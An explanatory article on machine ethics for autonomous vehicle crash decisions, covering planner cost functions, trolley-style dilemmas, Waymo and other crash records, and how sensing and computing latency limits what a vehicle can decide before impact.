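# Machine ethics for crash decisions in autonomous vehicles

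## What an autonomous vehicle decides when a crash cannot be avoided

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least in some conditions, with no human ready to take over immediately. Some AV crashes would happen even if the sensors and software worked perfectly, because other people on the road do unexpected things. In the last moments before an impact, the software still controls the steering and brakes, so it may affect who is harmed and how badly. Machine ethics for crash decisions is the study of what the software should do in those moments and who should decide that.

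Suppose an AV is driving along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans. The car is too close to stop in time by braking alone. It could steer left around the pedestrian, but a cyclist is riding beside it on that side. If the AV brakes in its lane, it will probably hit the pedestrian at a reduced speed. If it brakes and steers left, it will probably miss the pedestrian but may hit the cyclist. A human driver would react, and nobody would assume afterwards that the driver had followed a policy, whereas the AV's response comes from calculations that engineers designed in advance.

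### The driving loop

Many times a second, driving software senses its surroundings, predicts how other road users will move, generates possible trajectories, chooses one and acts on it. The American robotaxi operator Waymo describes its current version of this cycle in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

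The vehicle uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to get the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras capture signs and the colour of traffic lights, while radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The software merges these signals over time into a set of objects, which in the example are a pedestrian, a cyclist and two vans. Each object has a position, and the people also have a direction of travel. A detailed map adds what the company already knows about the street.

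The software next predicts what the pedestrian and cyclist will do. It has to work with likelihoods, because the pedestrian may freeze, jump back or keep walking, and the cyclist may or may not notice what is happening. A part of the software called the planner then generates candidate trajectories and selects one. Each trajectory is a planned path with a speed at every point, usually covering the next few seconds.

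In Waymo's vehicles, a separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and intervenes if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo does not explain in either account what this layer does when every available path risks a collision. The vehicle then converts the selected trajectory into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The sensors measure the result, and the cycle starts again.

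Waymo also uses a slower component, a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. The company considers such models too slow for real-time control, so the fast part of the system handles split-second emergencies. Not all manufacturers separate the steps this way. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla is pursuing a camera-only, end-to-end system, in which a learned model turns images more or less directly into driving commands.

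### Where a value judgement enters

A planner can only choose between trajectories if something ranks them. Engineers often supply the ranking as a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a number so that the planner can pick the lowest. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a small example for a car that should stay on a desired path and steer smoothly:

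J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the distance between the car and the desired path at moment i, and δ is the steering angle. The first sum grows as the car strays from the path, and the second grows as it steers more abruptly. The weights C₁ and C₂ set the relative importance of the two sums. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift further from the path.

Nobody would call C₂ an ethical parameter. But the same arithmetic extends to injuries, and there the weights start to look different. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, writes a basic version as

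f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

where X stands for the possible outcomes of one trajectory, P(x | X) is the probability of a particular outcome given that trajectory, and s(x) is its severity. Goodall regards the outcomes and probabilities as the hardest part technically and the severity function as the hardest part morally, since it has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) builds on the same product, defining risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm, with harm running from 0 to 1. Its planner attaches a risk value for every road user to every trajectory.

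Invented numbers for the opening case illustrate the calculation. Suppose that braking in lane gives an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian, with a harm of 0.4 because the car has slowed. The expected harm is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Braking and steering left leaves a 10% chance of hitting the pedestrian with the same harm, and adds a 40% chance of hitting the cyclist with a harm of 0.6. The expected harm is then 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28, so the planner steers towards the cyclist. Now suppose the designer thinks it worse to endanger someone whom the emergency did not originally threaten, and multiplies the cyclist's harm by 1.5. The weighted total for steering left is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, so the planner brakes in its lane, and the weight alone has changed which person the car is more likely to hit.

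Published engineering documents contain numbers of this kind. Teller and Lombrozo (2014), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, a Google patent, describe an AV that has stopped behind a large truck and cannot see the traffic light. Their method compares the value of a better view with the risks of moving into the next lane. It multiplies the severity of each bad event by its probability:

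| Possible event | Severity | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the AV | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the AV | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the AV from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The AV hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses information it has now | 10 | 10% | 1 |

In the patent's example, hitting a pedestrian is ten thousand times as severe as losing part of the camera's view, but the two carry the same penalty once severity is multiplied by probability, because hitting a pedestrian is so much less likely. The figures only illustrate a method, and the patent is not evidence that any car on the road has used them. Still, someone had to choose the severity score of 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian, because no measurement of the street could provide it.

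A designer who dislikes such trade-offs can instead use constraints, limits that no trajectory may cross. Gerdes and Thornton point out that it makes little sense to weight a collision with a pedestrian a million times as heavily as a change of steering angle when the designer means that the car should avoid the collision however abruptly it must steer. Constraints work as long as some trajectory satisfies all of them. When none does, the problem has no mathematical solution, but the car must still do something. A common remedy is to temporarily replace each constraint with a very large penalty so that the planner finds the least bad violation, but this brings back the weights in the situation where the designer most wanted to avoid them.

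In learned systems, developers make this judgement when they design the training. Waymo trains its driving model partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, where the model receives rewards or penalties for what it does. A second model, the Critic, flags lapses in safety, legality, smoothness and comfort. Choosing how heavily to penalise a hard stop compared with a close pass is like choosing C₁ and C₂, although the choice may be much harder to find in the finished system.

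### Ordinary driving, emergencies and unavoidable crashes

Debates about AV ethics often conflate situations that require quite different decisions from a planner. Most of the time nobody is about to crash, and the software shifts small risks between people whenever it sets a following distance or decides how much room to leave a pedestrian waiting at a corner. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) used 683 simulated traffic scenarios to measure how the choice of perspective affects the distribution of risk. They ran one planner with three cost functions. The "egoistic" function counted risk only from the AV's perspective, the "altruistic" one counted it only from the perspectives of other road users, and the "collective" one averaged the two. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle arrived,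 while the other two versions stopped and let it pass.

The collective planner exposed the AV to 7.5–8.7% more risk than the egoistic planner did, and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4–22.3%. Pure altruism produced the highest total risk because it put so much on the AV. The other vehicles at the junction kept to fixed paths whatever the AV did, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about its next move. The percentages are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size on real streets. The direction still matters because a designer's choices distribute risk even if the designer never thinks about crashes.

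The AV faces a different problem when braking can prevent the crash. If the pedestrian in the opening case had stepped out further ahead, the AV could have stopped without harming anyone. Gerdes and Thornton simulate a milder version of this case, in which an obstacle blocks the lane and the car can stop, pass on the left or use the shoulder. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there. If they are softer, it goes around the obstacle when the way is clear. The outcome still depends on how the planner weighs mobility against traffic law, but the planner has a safe option and does not need to compare victims.

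A crash is unavoidable when every manoeuvre still physically open to the vehicle carries a high probability of a collision. Roboticists use a stricter concept, the inevitable collision state, from which every future trajectory ends in a collision. When a crash is unavoidable, the vehicle may have few options. In Goodall's example, an AV is waiting at a red light with queued vehicles on all sides while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The AV cannot avoid the crash and can at most make it less severe.

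The moral difficulty arises when a crash is unavoidable and the remaining manoeuvres endanger different people. Goodall adapts a case in which a bus veers into an AV's lane on a two-lane bridge. The AV can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving no one else. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash involving both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash in the unlikely event that the bus corrects its course and otherwise causes a severe one. The choice therefore depends not only on the possible outcomes but also on how much risk to accept for a chance that nobody gets hurt.

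Engineers have tested working planners in such situations. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes one test for a research car from the AV company nuTonomy. While the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, the engineers gave its planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead. Under the test's conditions, the car could not avoid a collision. The engineers first applied one penalty to any collision, then gave different priorities to collisions that would be the AV's fault and those that a third party would cause. How often such situations occur in real traffic is disputed.

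### The trolley problem and the tunnel problem

Philosophers were discussing forced choices between victims long before AVs existed. In 1967 Philippa Foot imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only steer from a track with five workers on it to a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle the trolley problem in 1976. In the best-known version, a bystander can pull a switch to divert the trolley from five people towards one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many people accept pulling the switch but reject pushing the person, though both kill one person to save five. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, follows Thomson and the philosopher Frances Kamm in using "trolley problem" to mean the question of why it is permissible to kill fewer people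 to save more in some circumstances and not in others.

The philosopher Jason Millar applied the dilemma to a driverless car in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are travelling in an AV on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a narrow tunnel, when a child runs out and trips in the middle of the lane. The car can hit and kill the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill you. Millar asks how the car should react and who should decide, and thinks commentators had neglected the second question. He compares the choice to an end-of-life decision in medicine, where doctors generally may not impose their own answer on a patient, and argues that designers should often leave it to the person in the car.

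These thought experiments isolate a moral choice well, but they leave out much of what an AV's designers face. A bystander at a switch makes one decision on the spot, whereas programmers, as Goodall stresses, fix the logic of an AV's decision months or years ahead. A company then installs that logic in a whole fleet, so it works more like a regulation than a reflex. Goodall gives the example of an AV that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A program that minimises expected injury will steer the AV toward the helmeted rider, who is more likely to survive. This might be defensible as a single act, but as a standing rule it penalises riders for protecting themselves and, as Gerdes and Thornton add, discourages helmet use.

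The trolley cases also stipulate that either five people will die or one will, whereas an AV's software can only estimate what the objects around it are, where they will move and how severe the injuries from a collision would be. Nyholm adds that philosophy teachers usually tell students to set aside whether the person at the switch would go to prison, but legal and moral responsibility cannot be set aside after a real crash. Everyone at risk in the standard trolley cases is equally innocent. In traffic, one of the people at risk may have caused the danger by driving recklessly, and some philosophers think that person should bear more of the risk.

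### Machine ethics and its two routes

Machine ethics is the study of how to build autonomous machines that behave morally, including in situations their designers did not foresee. In one of its two broad approaches, designers write moral principles into the machine, either as rules it must obey or as a quantity, such as total harm, that it must minimise. Computers are good at both tasks, which is part of the appeal to engineers, but they follow instructions extremely literally. Goodall notes that an AV strictly forbidden to injure a human being could not brake suddenly to avoid a crash, because its passengers might get whiplash.

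The alternative is to have the machine learn values from people. Goodall compares this with automated translation, which improved greatly once programs learned from examples instead of relying on expert-written grammatical rules. Carnegie Mellon University's ALVINN, an early research vehicle, learned to steer after its neural network was trained on two minutes of human driving. Goodall suggests that a network could learn crash behaviour from simulations and recordings of crashes and near-crashes, with people scoring the responses as more or less ethical. However, the network's choices would be hard to explain, and a manufacturer could hide a bias towards passengers in its own cars. Goodall therefore proposes using written rules as outer limits and learning for the cases that the rules do not cover.

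Learning from people raises the question of whether the result supports a descriptive or a normative claim. A descriptive claim is about what people do choose or believe to be right, such as "Most people would have the AV brake in its lane." A good survey could show whether that is true or false. A normative claim is about what ought to be done, such as "The AV ought to brake in its lane." A person can accept every figure in the survey and still deny this second claim without contradiction.

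Goodall sees part of the difficulty, warning that a learning system may copy how people behave instead of what they believe. A driver might shove a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to escape a collision, and a network trained on a recording of this could learn to do the same. Asking people to score actions without the time pressure of a crash should give better training data, since the scores would reflect considered judgement instead of panic. But the scores would still only describe people's judgements. Concluding that the AV ought to follow them requires a further premise that connects what people judge to be right with what is right.

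## Whether real crashes leave the vehicle a choice

Writing principles into an AV and training it on people's judgements both assume that the vehicle will sometimes have a moral choice to make in a crash. Many engineers doubt this. The case for crash ethics, which owes much to Goodall, needs four premises:

1. Some crashes will remain unavoidable, however good the vehicle becomes.
2. In some of these crashes, more than one manoeuvre is still open to the vehicle.
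3. The vehicle can tell the likely outcomes of those manoeuvres apart.
4. The difference between the outcomes matters morally.

All four conditions must hold in the same crash. Unavoidable crashes in which the car has only one possible manoeuvre would not support the conclusion, however many there were, and neither would crashes in which the car's choice affects only minor damage, such as whether a door or a bumper is dented.

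### Crashes that good driving does not prevent

Goodall sets aside mechanical failures and software faults, which redundancy and maintenance can reduce, and assumes a vehicle that works perfectly. A robot can stay out of inevitable collision states by checking each planned path in advance for a point after which it could not avoid a crash. On a public road, this check would require knowing what every driver, pedestrian and animal is about to do. AV software instead uses a probabilistic model of how they usually behave, and a crash can follow when one of them behaves differently. Better sensors would not remove this risk, because no sensor can detect a decision that a pedestrian has not yet made.

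David Twohig, a former Waymo director, rejects the whole discussion in an interview reported in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He says trolley problems occupy journalists and philosophers but not engineers, because an AV must never get into such a situation. Engineers, he says, design it so that it never reacts too late, as a human might. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which develops driverless trucks, also disputes the realism of the trolley problem. But Twohig is describing a design goal, and a child can still run in front of a car that meets every reasonable design goal.

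The published record supports Twohig on the decline in crashes and Goodall on the fact that some still happen. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. It had about 3 serious-injury crashes, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from the human benchmark. Even so, its overall injury rate amounts to roughly 180 injury crashes over that distance, regardless of who caused them.

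These are the company's own figures, and they depend on an adjustment for the injury crashes that human drivers never report. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, instead read the crash reports that AV companies filed with the American regulator from 2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The judgement is subjective, and about half the Waymos in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Still, two quite different methods both show that crashes become much rarer but don't disappear.

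There is much less evidence on deaths. Goodall cites American figures showing that human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 65 million miles. If an AV were no better, its chance of driving N million miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−N/65), which falls to 1% at about 300 million miles. Waymo has covered most of that distance, and at least one person has died in a crash involving its cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcycle hit a turning Waymo from behind. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital.

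### What the car could still do

The second premise has less support from the record, because in most reported crashes somebody else hits the AV. In the full set of 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, which covers several companies and includes test drives, the AV was stationary in 429 and was the striking vehicle in 68. Understanding AI reviews 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, somebody hit a stationary Waymo from another direction in 12, and somebody crashed into a moving Waymo in another 12. In two, nothing touched the Waymo, and in the remaining four the fault was mixed or unclear.

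Some recent serious crashes were of this kind. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) reproduces the company's report on a collision in Miami Beach in July 2026. A Waymo had slowed to a stop when a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into the front of the Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) gives the police account of a crash in Dallas the following month, in which a car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. It is hard to see how a moral rule could have helped the stationary Waymo in Miami Beach, and nothing in the Dallas account suggests that the Waymo there had a choice between victims.

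However, counts of who hit whom are better evidence of fault than of whether the vehicle had a choice. A stationary AV with a truck approaching from behind might have room to pull forward, perhaps towards a pedestrian. Crash narratives such as the Miami Beach one describe movements and impacts but not the trajectories the planner rejected, so nobody can calculate from them how often the vehicle could have made a different manoeuvre.

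*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* gives a more general reason to doubt the second premise. It argues from vehicle dynamics, the study of how cars respond to steering and braking, that the best response in every realistic case of this kind is the car's best emergency stop. Part of the physics is that tyres have limited grip, so a car that uses some of it to turn has less left for slowing down. If the argument is right, the car could make other manoeuvres in these cases but would never have a good reason to choose them.

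Goodall disagrees about the physics, at least at highway speeds, where braking and swerving together is often more effective than braking alone. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video* shows an example from city driving, in which a driverless Waymo in Austin swerves around a person who has just fallen off a scooter into the road. Waymo's co-chief executive released the clip, so it is not a random sample, but one case is enough to show that stopping is not always the best manoeuvre. The swerve hit no one else, so the case was not a dilemma.

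Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a crash in Mountain View, California, in which a test vehicle's human driver took control when a car on the left moved abruptly towards its lane. The driver moved right and hit a motorcyclist who had just pulled out from behind to pass. Waymo's simulation indicated that its software, which was tracking both the car and the motorcycle, would have slowed, shifted slightly within its lane and hit neither, avoiding what looked like a choice between them. This is the best kind of evidence for the engineers' position, although it comes from the company's own simulation. Some apparent dilemmas exist only because a driver has not seen everything or has noticed the danger too late.

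### The collision in Santa Monica

The most informative recent case is a Waymo's collision with a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency investigating the crash. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was driving north, empty, at 17 mph. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, ran between it and the large SUV ahead, and crossed into the Waymo's path.

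According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If the human brakes as hard as the software, at 7 metres per second squared, starting about 0.3 seconds later is enough to explain the difference.

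Neither account mentions whether the car could have steered away. The queue of waiting cars was to its left, and the kerb that the girl was running towards was to its right. The car had no passenger whose safety might have to be weighed against hers. On these facts, braking in the lane was probably best for everyone, and an ethical rule for choosing between victims would not have applied.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, thinks this is the wrong moment to examine. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (Koopman, 2026), he objects that Waymo's human model measures only how a driver responds once a conflict is visible. A careful driver outside a school at drop-off time would expect a child to appear between the cars and would slow down beforehand. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened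 an investigation into whether the Waymo had exercised appropriate caution. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but NTSB investigators note that a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

A rough calculation supports Koopman. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced the square by 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph the square is only 15² = 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car before it reached the girl. This assumes that she appeared at the same distance ahead, although a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out. But it suggests that choosing to drive 2 mph slower before anyone was in danger could have mattered more than any decision the car could make afterwards.

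Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) reports that in simulation the company's software prevented more than half of potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing early to let another vehicle turn. Waymo presents this as evidence of good driving, which it is, but it is also evidence that the decisions that most affect who gets hurt come before the emergency.

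Other decisions come after the impact. In 2023 a car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a vehicle from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Understanding AI recounts that the Cruise car braked and ended up on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over the teenager's foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Both cars had more time to decide than a planner has before an impact. But the right action depended on where the person was in relation to the wheels, which is why the Cruise car should have stayed where it was and the Waymo should have moved.

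### Telling the outcomes apart

The third premise requires the vehicle to have this sort of knowledge. Himmelreich (2018) argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* that technical limitations put the assumptions behind trolley cases in tension with one another. The car must react too late or be too limited to avoid a collision, yet still perceive the scene and control its path well enough to select a victim. A car with that much foresight would usually have slowed down already.

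In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids distrust the comparison between trolley cases and real crashes, partly because of the differences in certainty and responsibility already noted. But they write that collisions are sometimes unavoidable, so somebody still has to program the response.

A defender of the third premise doesn't have to claim certainty, because a planner needs only estimates that differ by more than their likely error. Only some cases meet this condition. In the invented example of the pedestrian and the cyclist, steering left scored better by only 0.04, and the two manoeuvres tie if the estimated harm to the cyclist rises from 0.6 to 0.7. An injury model is unlikely to be that precise about a particular stranger, and having only a fraction of a second makes the estimates rougher still. Goodall therefore wants the planner to consider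 the confidence in each estimate as well as the estimate itself.

Larger differences are easier for a vehicle to detect. A vehicle that can distinguish a pedestrian from an empty lane, or an impact at 6 mph from one at 14 mph, has enough information for some very important decisions. The premise that the vehicle has a choice is therefore plausible for coarse comparisons but weak for the fine ones common in thought experiments, such as between a doctor and a thief.

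### Rare dilemmas and ordinary risks

Some engineers would rather avoid the fourth premise by having the car brake instead of choosing whom to harm. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* answers that the car will react in some way whatever its designers intend. Either its programming addresses the crash explicitly or its "overall driving control setup" determines the result implicitly. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, extend the point to how risk is distributed in everyday driving, which raises moral questions that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid.

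Two of the crashes that Understanding AI reviewed show how braking or stopping can put other people at risk. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and moved into the right lane after a dog entered the road, and another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. The report does not make clear how suddenly the Waymo braked, but avoiding the dog may have endangered people. Near the Golden Gate Bridge, a Waymo that could not continue stopped in the right lane of a freeway just past an entrance ramp. After more than two minutes, an SUV tried to drive around it and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo excludes crashes of this kind from its comparison with human drivers, because it counts only those in which something touched the Waymo. Stopping can look neutral partly because this harm to others is not counted.

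People also disagree about how often true dilemmas occur, and whether their rarity makes them unimportant. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* relays Samuel Schwartz's argument that people drive an estimated 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so even one trolley case per 12 billion miles would mean about a thousand a year. That rate is hypothetical, but fleet data cannot yet rule it out. At that rate, Waymo's 271 million miles would be expected to contain about 0.02 cases. Even if a review of all those miles found no dilemma, the usual statistical rule for zero events, which divides three by the number of miles, means the true rate could still be as high as one per 90 million miles, or more than 130,000 cases a year worldwide.

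Himmelreich would rather look at ordinary driving, where a whole fleet repeats the same design choice. Himmelreich's *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day* calls extreme situations "a distraction" from questions such as how cars should behave at a crosswalk. Because such questions affect everyone in a city, Himmelreich thinks they need a political answer more than a philosopher's moral one. De Freitas and colleagues also doubt that dilemmas help engineers or lawyers much, and propose practical tests of whether an AV drives with common sense. One such test could be approaching a school at drop-off time. These are good reasons to spend less time on tunnel and footbridge dilemmas, but they don't refute the fourth premise, because setting the pass mark for a driving test requires a moral judgement about how much risk to a child is acceptable for a faster journey.

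Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan proposed a statistical version of the dilemma, which arises in ordinary driving. A fleet that always passes a little closer to cyclists changes how many cyclists die, although no single trip contains a dilemma. Suppose that a fleet overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year on two-lane roads. With one setting, it hits 10 cyclists and 10 oncoming cars. With another, it drives 20 centimetres closer to the cyclists and hits 14 cyclists and 5 oncoming cars. The second setting causes fewer crashes in total, but more of them involve cyclists. With either setting, only about one overtake in five million ends in a crash, and no passenger would notice the difference.

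This version depends much less on the first three premises. No crash has to be unavoidable at the moment of choice, the car can clearly take more than one position in the lane, and engineers need to know only how the frequencies change, not how a particular overtake will turn out. Koopman's advice about parked cars has the same structure. In January 2026, a Zoox robotaxi hit a car door as a driver was opening it, and the company called the contact unavoidable. Koopman replied that a careful driver who expected the door to open might have slowed or moved left in the lane. Moving left would have given more room to the door and less to anything on the other side.

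Finding such effects in real data takes a long time. By the end of 2024, Teoh and colleagues found only three police-reportable Waymo crashes involving cyclists. The rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo could have been much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists than human drivers. Waymo's later figures are far more encouraging, with 9 cyclist crashes causing injury, compared with 65 expected from the human benchmark. But that is too few crashes to show whether another 20 centimetres of passing distance would have prevented a few of them.

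## What can be decided in the time available

An AV that has a choice in a crash must make it before the options run out. Latency is the delay between an event in the world and the vehicle's physical response to it. For every tenth of a second of latency, a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres before it brakes or steers in response. The time each part of the driving loop takes therefore limits how much moral reasoning the car can do.

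### Where the time goes

The delay begins in the sensors and ends in the steering and brakes. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports delays in a car that a person was driving remotely. It estimates that the camera accounted for about 120 milliseconds (ms), from the physical event to the arrival of the image at the computer, and the steering for about 270 ms. Both figures are rough because they come from subtracting the delays that could be measured from a total, and a purpose-built AV may well do better.

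He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that a full-size AV running the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe took 522 ms on average to get from sensor data to a driving decision. Preparing the data took 91 ms, working out the car's own position 31 ms, perception 281 ms and planning 119 ms. In the slowest 1% of cycles, the total exceeded 1,037 ms. Message passing between programs accounted for 369 ms of the average, and He and Shi estimate that letting the programs share memory would cut the total to 290 ms.

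He and Shi do not time prediction separately. As a rough guide, *REACT* (2025), a collision-avoidance system that assesses the risk from surrounding traffic, responds in 35–50 ms on average on a small onboard computer. Compact designs can be faster. The end-to-end system in *Beyond Planning* (2026) spends about 16 ms on perception and less than 0.5 ms on control in simulation, although these figures exclude camera and brake delays. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) reports a significant cut in the company's "pixels-to-actuation" latency but gives no figure in milliseconds, so outsiders cannot compare its cars' latency with that of these research systems.

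Driving systems built on large vision-language models are usually much slower than conventional ones. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) timed a range of published driving models on one type of graphics processor. Conventional models took 63–85 ms per plan, while those built on vision-language models or world models that predict how a scene will develop took between 0.49 and 4.1 seconds. The model in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) takes 0.88 seconds even on a data-centre chip, and 1.10 seconds with added steps that tie its reasoning to objects in the scene.

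NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) produces a trajectory in 29 ms without written reasoning and in 99 ms when it first writes about 40 tokens, or word fragments, explaining what it will do. So a car with a fast enough processor can write a short reason within a tenth of a second. Huang and colleagues timed a later model in the same family at 959 ms on older hardware.

Laboratory timings also leave out much of the delay in a real car. Huang and colleagues ran their models in a full-scale vehicle. One model needed 1.03 seconds to compute a plan but took 1.50 seconds from camera image to finished plan. A conventional model called LTF, which had taken 0.069 seconds in the laboratory, took 0.81 seconds.

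How much delay a car can tolerate depends on the situation. In the simulations of *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), collision rates stayed at or below 25% with up to 100 ms of added delay but rose to 83–100% at 200 ms. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a more gradual decline, with the success rate falling from 52% at 100 ms to under 1% at one second. On Huang and colleagues' real car, which drove at no more than 4 metres per second, LTF completed every trip with one second of added delay and failed only with two seconds.

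This is partly because a slow car covers less ground during the delay. Huang and colleagues also found that simulated cars coped well with an old camera image as long as they kept updating their own speed and position, but crashed when they repeated an old command. This finding is reassuring for ordinary driving but much less so for emergencies, because the plan omits any pedestrian who steps out after the camera took the image.

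Manufacturers keep slow models away from urgent decisions, as Waymo does with its vision-language model. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explains in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car. The Chinese carmaker XPeng has removed the language step between seeing and acting, according to CleanTechnica's *Volkswagen Becomes XPENG's First Customer for VLA 2.0 Intelligent Driving System* (2026).

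### How people compare

*Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* (Bauder, Paula and colleagues, 2024) reports that accident reconstruction experts assume drivers take 0.8–1.3 seconds to brake and 0.6–1.2 seconds to steer. These times run from the moment the hazard calls for a reaction until the vehicle starts to respond, so they include moving a foot to the pedal. In the paper's own simulator study of dashboard warnings, 32 drivers averaged 0.69 seconds for braking and 0.58 for steering, but they were fairly young and had few distractions. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an average reaction time of 1.25–1.5 seconds under normal driving conditions. Road designers allow 2.5 seconds to cover slow drivers and surprises.

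A well-engineered AV can react faster than all of these times, but automation does not guarantee it. Adding the camera and steering delays of the remotely driven car to He and Shi's average gives about 0.9 seconds. This sum is rough because the figures come from different vehicles, but it suggests that some research AVs react no faster than an alert person.

### A pedestrian 12 metres ahead

Suppose an AV is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, when a pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead. The car can brake at 8 m/s². If its speed is v, its latency t, its braking rate a and the distance d, its speed on impact follows from

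v_impact² = v² − 2a(d − vt)

The term vt is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. This is 2.8 metres with a latency of 0.2 seconds, which assumes a fast computer, sensors and brakes. The car then has 9.2 metres left for braking and hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. If the decision takes another 0.1 seconds, the impact speed rises to about 30 km/h and the impact energy increases by almost 50%.

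| Latency | Distance before braking | Speed on impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 3 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 24 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 4.2 m | 30 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 38 km/h |
| 0.8 s | 11.1 m | 48 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 12 m (no braking) | 50 km/h |

A human driver who takes more than 0.86 seconds to react hits the pedestrian before the car begins to slow. Even a car with no latency would not quite stop in time.

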